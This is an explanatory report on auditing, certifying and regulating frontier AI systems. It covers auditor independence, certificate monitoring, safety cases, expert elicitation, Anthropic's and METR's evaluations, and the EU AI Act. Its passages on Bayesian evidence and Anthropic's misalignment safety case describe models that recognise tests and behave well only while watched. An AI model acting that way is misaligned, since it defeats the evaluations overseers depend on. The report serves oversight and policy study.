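Under the proposal, lead auditors could not hold shares in a company they audit. Their firms would have to keep auditing separate from consulting, disclose financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people who move between the firm and the developer. Payment could not depend on the findings. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would also have to pay for the audit.

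Auditing firms are also supposed to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. Staying below that level is hard in an industry with so few companies. A firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 16.7% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for frontier AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

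The auditors would choose their own methods and could widen their inquiry if they found something worrying. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditors would record its objections, but it could not rewrite the conclusions. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The company would also have to promise not to train its models on the auditors' private tests.

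Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets. The proposed solution is for auditors to work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. This protects the company but also means fewer people can check the auditors' work.

### Keeping a certificate current

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates usually last three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year. That may be often enough to check policies and responsibilities, which change slowly, but it is much too infrequent for a chat assistant that changes every few weeks.

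Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the system's settings and behaviour, and alert the auditors if either moved outside the certificate's limits.

Each certificate, like the chat assistant's, would list the conditions it depends on. It would also define what counts as a material change. If one occurred, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. Certificates could also expire after a set time.

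Nobody has agreed how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new assessment. Suppose the chat assistant's company makes a small change to its website every two weeks, and the certifier sends 300 test requests each time. That quick check has a 95% chance of catching a jump in the harm rate to 1 in 100. If the rate rises only to the certificate's limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 26%.

Quick checks also raise false alarms. If the harm rate stays at 1 in 2,000, half the limit, there is an 86% chance of at least one failure in the 13 checks between March and August. A certifier who withdrew the certificate after one failure would therefore probably withdraw it from an assistant that still met the limit. A full retest would be a better response to a failure. The certifier should also require one after any new model version, whatever the quick check finds.

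Withdrawing a certificate helps only if buyers hear about it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website that lists each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. The certifier's contract with the developer also has to allow withdrawal over the developer's objections, because otherwise the developer could keep advertising the certificate.

### What developers do with the findings

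Most outside assessments have been much more limited than AAL-2. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed current practice in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Assessments were usually one-off, and companies often updated their systems without giving the evaluators access again. Many evaluators worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones.

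Even a thorough assessment reduces risk only if the developer acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identifies 1,120 findings, of which 211 describe a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer. It classes 179 of these as significant risks, and for 154 of those (86%) it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the developer.

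A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would have counted as not responding. The 86% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of findings the companies ignored than to an estimate of that share. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that tests by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers fixed before release.

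Still, a buyer who reads about a hazard usually can't find out whether the company dealt with it. The researchers found a government policy response to 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying the fixes, as in the food, drug and finance industries. A certifier could start by requiring a written response to every serious finding within a fixed time, then retesting before renewing the certificate. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal.

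### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

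Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or has no tool.

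The city's enforcement did little to settle the matter. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of it. The responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints, but received only two in about two years. When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

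The law defines an independent auditor and gives audits an expiry date. Its weakness is that employers largely decide whether they need an audit, and few people check their decisions. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than employers in New York, so it should be easier to list the companies that need an audit. It would be harder to make sure that each company declares all its models.

### The White House accord

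On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
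2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan reports that each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the board committee's meeting by then. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

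Awkwardly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. Auditors could point out gaps in the draft standards, but a firm that helped write the standards would later be auditing its own work.

The auditors' task is also unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether the controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm could assess controls by reviewing records once a year, while monitoring suggests continuous access to the models. A company could meet the December deadline with either kind of contract.

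Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if those rules favoured accredited firms. It also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The criticism is still correct, and Brundage and colleagues had asked for most of these rules in January.

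Desai also argues that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, while traditional auditors know how to examine governance and internal controls. For the chat assistant's company, one team could test whether the output filter works while another checks who is allowed to turn it off. A lead auditor would then have to make sure that nothing went unchecked because each team assumed the other was covering it.

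The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted to move away from this arrangement and asked for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Even if payment doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect a favourable report to bring more work. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can go wrong when auditors rely on a few large clients. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors.

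### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something closer to continuous auditing. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

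Anthropic committed to this in September. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that METR has six evaluators there and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The arrangement goes well beyond AAL-1 on access but falls short of AAL-3, which also calls for several accredited auditors and an oversight body that receives their unredacted reports.

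Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture has a different kind of interest, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. The income from the partnership may be small for a firm of Accenture's size, but anyone relying on its assessment should know about it.

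The freedom to publish conclusions doesn't extend to all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

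That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a faster way to build AI could itself increase the risk. METR was also able to disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outsider can't check whether METR chose the right one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with its own experts could then check the reasoning without making the secrets public.

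Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluators. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they shouldn't trust METR, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated somebody at the audited company would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

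It is hard for outsiders to tell whether evaluators have been captured, meaning that they have come to serve the interests of the company they evaluate. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment criticised some of its claims but agreed overall, which is consistent both with the assessment being sound and with METR being too lenient. Because there are few experts, some social ties between evaluators and developers are almost unavoidable. Brundage and colleagues would accept recent employees of AI companies as specialist subcontractors where necessary, but not as lead auditors.

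Gyges's point about authority is stronger. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) called the access permanent, but it began as a voluntary commitment by the company. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors after a critical report, because their authority comes from the law. An evaluator who knows the company could end the arrangement may soften a finding without being asked.

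Anthropic has financial reasons to care about METR's findings. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A good report from METR could reassure investors, and a bad one could lower the share price.

Amodei now wants a law on frontier AI, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators among the principles for it. Such a law could stop a company from ending the evaluators' access. It would still have to specify who selects and pays them, because a company that can choose its evaluators may pick the ones it expects to be lenient.

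## Combining the evidence by expert judgement

Suppose the chat assistant gave no usable recipe in response to 2,995 test requests, and one red team failed to get one. A second red team got most of a recipe, and the company's auditors found that six engineers could switch off the output filter. The certifier has to combine these results into one judgement about the assistant's safety, even though they aren't measured in a common unit.

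Certification would require judgement even if software had run and graded every test. People chose the 12 chemicals, set the limit of 1 in 1,000, and decided that the red teams had tried hard enough, although another week might have produced the rest of the recipe. If two chemists think the partial recipe is useless and a third thinks any student could complete it, the certifier has to decide how much weight to give each opinion. Somebody also has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

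### How much evidence is enough

Kaur uses two numbers, which people must supply, to calculate how strong the evidence for a release has to be. The prior odds, O, are the odds, before the test, that the assistant is unsafe. The cost ratio, L, is the cost of releasing an unsafe assistant divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one.

Releasing the assistant is the better choice when

P(unsafe) × cost of a bad release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

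This means that the odds that the assistant is unsafe, after the test, must be no higher than 1 ÷ L. A test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so the highest acceptable ratio is

τ = 1 ÷ (L × O)

If a bad release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. Kaur again assumes that a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one. A clean result then has to cover 915 trials if the unsafe harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

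The chat assistant's 2,995 clean requests have a likelihood ratio of about 0.22. Starting from even odds, that justifies release only if a bad release would be at most 4.5 times as bad as a delay. Most people would probably set that ratio much higher for toxic chemicals. In practice, the certifier's 95% confidence level implies a judgement about how bad the harm would be compared with a delay, even though it looks like a technical convention.

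No test of the assistant measures L, and the company, its customers and the people who might be poisoned would probably choose different values for it. The prior odds could come partly from the record of earlier versions, but somebody has to judge how similar version 4.1 is to them. Somebody also has to choose how often a safe assistant would fail. If it never failed, 4,603 clean requests would be enough at a rate of 0.1%, instead of 9,204.

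The prior can remove the need for a test. With a cost ratio of 100 and prior odds of 1 to 100, τ is 1, and the formula allows release before any requests are sent. Kaur therefore wants developers to publish L and O with each result, and to register their decision criteria beforehand. A company that chose these numbers after seeing the result could justify almost any release.

To combine several results, the certifier must also judge whether they are independent. If they are, and they use the same definition of unsafe, the certifier can multiply their likelihood ratios. A failed campaign by the more discriminating red team described earlier has a ratio of 0.11, which would bring the combined ratio down to about 0.025. But suppose the certifier thinks that 1 in 10 unsafe assistants would recognise every test and behave well throughout. Those assistants would pass both the fixed test and the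 red-teaming, so the combined ratio could not fall below 0.1, however many such tests the certifier ran. Reaching 0.01 would require a different kind of evidence, for example from monitoring real use or examining the model's internals.

### Building a safety case

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that other people can find its weak points. It starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. For the chat assistant, the top claim might be that between 1 March and 31 August 2027, an untrained member of the public is very unlikely to poison anyone using instructions from version 4.1.

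| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant gives usable instructions in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | 2,995 clean requests, with a grader checked against the version without safeguards | The public's requests resemble the test requests, and the assistant behaves the same way in use |
| 2. One person can't make enough attempts to get round that limit | The company closes any account that sends 20 such requests | Attackers won't open dozens of accounts |
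| 3. An untrained person with instructions would probably still fail to make the chemical | Trials in which few novices with AI models completed laboratory work | Results from biology, with older models, apply to chemistry |
| 4. The safeguards will stay on | An audit of who can switch off the filter, and alerts when anybody does | Staff follow the procedure between audits |

The strongest objection is to the second sub-claim because, as the threat assessment showed, an attacker with 50 accounts would probably get at least one usable answer if the assistant is right at the limit. The top claim would then depend almost entirely on the third sub-claim, and some toxic chemicals are much easier to make than a virus. The company could respond by requiring a verified phone number for each account. It could also narrow the top claim to people with a single account, but this would make the claim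 easier to defend without protecting anyone.

How the sub-claims fit together matters as much as the evidence for each. Suppose an assessor gives each of the first three a 90% chance of being true and assumes the fourth. If the top claim needed all three, and they were independent, its chance would be 73%. But the third is a back-up for the other two, so the top claim fails only if the third and at least one of the others are both false. That raises the figure to 98%. The assessor should be suspicious of this number because the failures may be related. For example, somebody determined enough to open 50 accounts is also more likely to persist with the chemistry.

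### Attacking a real safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a much longer safety case about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It has eight numbered claims, two with their own sub-claims, and a list of limitations. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on earlier models, training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training it actually used, and its alignment tests. From each argument, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

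Four separate reasons to think something unlikely can together justify thinking it very unlikely, provided that they don't share a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from alignment tests could both be too favourable. Kaur suggests checking such combinations by calculating the most that each piece of evidence could change the odds, and rejecting any safety case that claims more confidence than the total allows. Kaur is not confident that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

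Anthropic also states, as a separate claim, that its threat modelling is sufficient. Barnett and Thiergart had asked developers to declare that assumption. Stating it lets a critic challenge it by describing a route to harm that the company left out.

Outside reviewers have already criticized Anthropic's reasoning about another risk, that AI could automate research and development (R&D) and so lead to catastrophe. In February, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. The risk may still be very low, but a reader who relied on Anthropic's argument would have been too confident that it was.

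Assumptions can also fail without anybody noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its safety classifiers had lasted eleven months, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. To support the fourth sub-claim for the chat assistant, the company would need evidence that the filter is running on every request, as well as a test showing that it works.

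### Asking experts for estimates

Where a safety case needs a number that nobody can measure, the assessor can ask experts for it. Structured expert elicitation is a way of doing this that limits the influence of loud or senior people. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. The organiser asks calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. If an expert gives 20 ranges, each with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the right answer. An expert whose ranges contain only 11 is overconfident, and the organiser can give that person's estimates less weight.
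2. Each expert makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons.
3. The experts compare their reasons, then revise their estimates separately.
4. The organiser combines the revised estimates by a rule chosen beforehand.

The last step can change the result a lot. Suppose three experts put the chance that the assistant is unsafe at 1%, 10% and 50%. With a cost ratio of 100 and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the first expert would require 21 clean requests and the third 9,204. Averaging the three probabilities gives 20%, which requires about 6,500 requests. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, another standard method, gives 9% and requires about 4,700. If a certifier reports only the combined figure, readers can't see that one expert saw almost no need for a test.

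Calibration questions about AI risk are hard to write because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to ask about. An organiser could instead ask experts to predict the results of unpublished uplift trials, but an expert who does this well may still estimate the chance of a disaster poorly.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how far discussion helps experts agree about AI safety. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so that measured agreement would not rise just because two partners had persuaded each other.

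Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% of the time afterwards, both close to chance. Agreement was clearly better than chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, where it reached 68%. The discussions evidently did little for agreement in general, but they may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were reliable. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

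Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from the 92 clearest pairs of proposals, those where a confident researcher's scores for the two differed by at least two points. They estimate that experienced researchers would match the labels 77% of the time, or 83% on a stricter measure that covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, give or take about 10 percentage points, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 points.

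A certifier therefore has little reason yet to replace a panel of experts with a model. But the 77% doesn't measure how reliable expert opinion ordinarily is, because Baig and colleagues had removed the close calls. The experts also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a panel with several days might agree more often. The study also doesn't show whether the experts were right, since it measured only their agreement about research ideas.

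### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide that a model has crossed a threshold

Both companies have set levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. In September, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 was only modestly different and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic thought kept it below the threshold. Comparing models this way saves work, but a series of small improvements could cross a threshold without any one of them looking important. Mowshowitz calls these marginal decisions "a function of vibes", though mostly good ones, and doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden change in advance.

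The threshold for AI R&D is more quantitative, because one part of it is a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. The April card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview reported an internal staff survey alongside test results and examples of the model falling short of the company's researchers. Staff see how a model performs on real work, which a benchmark may not capture, but they may find it hard to separate the model's contribution from that of new colleagues or more computing power.

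In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, however. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

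METR then spent 11 weeks on its own assessment, using internal data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times, which is below the threshold. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part due to AI.

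In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether that is enough reason to act depends on how much worse it would be to miss a real crossing than to take unnecessary precautions. If it would be 10 times as bad, the company should act as though a model has crossed whenever the chance is above about 9%. If it would be 100 times as bad, the company should do so whenever the chance is above about 1%. Anthropic and METR could agree on all the evidence and still reach different decisions if they disagreed about that ratio.

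OpenAI sometimes takes precautions before it is certain that a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says it is "treating" three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which doesn't require proof that they are. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold for Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model to the public, but with stronger protections. It monitors everything the model does as an agent for risky actions, even in training and evaluation, and it planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first.

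Anthropic handled its uncertainty about CB-2 differently. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the lower threshold, but not CB-2. It acknowledged some uncertainty about this judgement but still treated the model as below CB-2. That could be reasonable if the model was unlikely enough to have crossed CB-2, but readers can't tell without seeing the probability.

Developers can also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for AI R&D and novel weapons between its February and August risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the definitions became more detailed, and complains that the company concedes versions of several objections without changing its conclusions. More detail makes a threshold easier to check, but readers will wonder about a change made as models approach the threshold. A developer could address this concern by judging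 the same models under the old and new wording and publishing both decisions.

### Objections to relying on experts

Many of the people with the most relevant knowledge work for the developer and may own shares in it. Collecting their estimates separately and publishing the full spread would at least make it harder for managers to steer the result. Outside assessors have difficulties too, as the arrangements for embedded evaluators showed. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before release without payment and judged it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI R&D. But Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this, so readers can discount the conclusion, but they can't tell by how much.

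Experts may also share a blind spot. METR based its view of Mythos 5.2 partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, so its agreement with the company is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been. The ten researchers in TASTE all came from an AI safety fellowship or an AI safety research centre. A panel for the chat assistant should include people with different experience, such as a doctor who treats poisoning and a police chemist. It should also include somebody whose job is to argue against release.

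An AI reviewer could supply another opinion, and Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment case. But a developer's model may have learned the developer's assumptions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) also found that language models were persistently too optimistic when they judged the methods in research proposals, a bias that could lead a safety review to accept a weak case.

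Another objection is that putting numbers on guesses makes them look like measurements. AP (2026) summarized METR's assessment as finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary does not show that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting evidence about a model's abilities, its robustness and its developer's governance separately instead of combining it into one safety score. This avoids one kind of false precision, but whoever decides on the release still has to weigh the three together.

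Two people can agree that a risk is "low" while one means 1% and the other 10%, so using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. It is better to show how the decision changes with the guess. If the cost ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, and the prior odds that the chat assistant is unsafe anywhere from 1:100 to even, the assistant might need anything from no test to 13,806 clean requests. The certifier can't honestly choose one number from that range for everybody, but can report that, at a cost ratio of 100, the 2,995 clean requests justify release only for somebody who already thought there was less than about a 4% chance that the assistant was unsafe.

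## Reaching a legal determination

The certifier can advise the chat assistant's company on how strong the case for release is, but regulators and courts decide whether the release is lawful and who pays if somebody gets hurt. Test reports are only evidence in those decisions, so a judge may find against a company whose assistant passed every test, or in favour of one whose assistant failed some.

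### How a legal conclusion differs from a technical one

A technical conclusion describes the system, for instance as having a harm rate below 1 in 1,000. A legal determination applies a legal test to such facts. The test may be conformity, which means meeting the law's requirements. In a negligence claim, the test is whether the company took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible company would have taken. In a product liability claim, the test is whether the product was defective, which usually means less safe than people have a right to expect. An assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 could pass or fail any of these tests, depending on what the law requires and what else the company could have done.

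The law also sets a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. After 2,995 clean requests, the certifier who started from even odds still gave the assistant about an 18% chance of being unsafe. If a regulator's approval required the company to show that the assistant was at least 95% likely to be safe, the company would lose. In most American civil cases, the claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Somebody who sued over an assistant already in use would therefore lose on the same 18% if the case depended on whether the assistant was unsafe and the injury itself revealed little about that.

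Only a body with legal authority can make a legal determination, and the losing side can usually contest it. A company that dislikes a regulator's decision has to appeal, since it can't choose another regulator the way it could hire another certifier. The right to contest affects how useful a test is as evidence, because a company facing a fine will want to see the prompts it failed on and have its own experts check the grading, while certifiers prefer to keep test prompts private. A certifier who expects a dispute should therefore keep the prompts, answers and grades in a form that a court could examine in confidence.

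### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024. It also covers companies based elsewhere that sell AI systems or models in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its main requirements before sale apply to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Others are safety components of products that already need outside assessment, such as some medical devices.

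These requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore gain time by releasing a system in November 2027 without significantly changing its design afterwards.

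The public chat assistant is not high-risk merely because someone might ask it how to make a toxic chemical. But if the company sells a version that ranks job applicants, that version will have to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the Act's article on conformity assessment, sets out who checks that it meets them. Together with the 2026 amendments, it gives the following routes.

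| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring and all other listed uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if suitable standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

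A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess conformity. If a biometric system needs outside assessment and police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead.

The company would therefore assess its own recruitment tool. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the tool. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is a declaration rather than a certification, so an employer could not infer from the mark that any outsider had tested the tool. The Commission may later require notified bodies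 to assess tools for these uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

If a notified body is involved, it can examine the training and test data and run its own tests. If it can't verify conformity in any other way, it can ask for access to the model. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whoever did the original one. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

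### What a harmonised standard settles

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so companies need standards to know what to aim for. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the resulting harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as compliant with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

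The first such standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect from 14 October. Following the standard could help the company show that it has procedures for testing the recruitment tool, but would not create a presumption that the tool ranks applicants accurately.

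This arrangement gives private standards bodies considerable influence over what the law means in practice. In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Someone who lost a job because of a faulty ranking might reasonably want to know who decided the system's error rate was acceptable.

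A certificate or declaration lets a company start selling a system, but the presumption doesn't stop a regulator from changing its mind when it sees new evidence. If the system meets every requirement and still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authorities can order the provider to deal with the risk.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The model behind the chat assistant falls under separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Its developer doesn't need a notified body, a certificate or approval before release. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce any systemic risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

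Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and Meta as the main company that hasn't signed. Under the 2026 amendments, such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory can expect fewer requests for information, but the Commission can still conclude that it broke the law.

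Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. Christoph describes three powers, which it can use in sequence:

1. It can require documents, such as test reports and summaries of training data.
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an API or to the source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

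The European Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use these powers if discussions are not enough. A developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of continuing the case.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office similar powers over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. If the chat assistant's company trained its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the assistant. The Office could inspect the company's premises in the EU and reopen a settled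 case if the company had supplied misleading information.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Without enough evaluators of its own, the office would have to rely heavily on the developers' tests.

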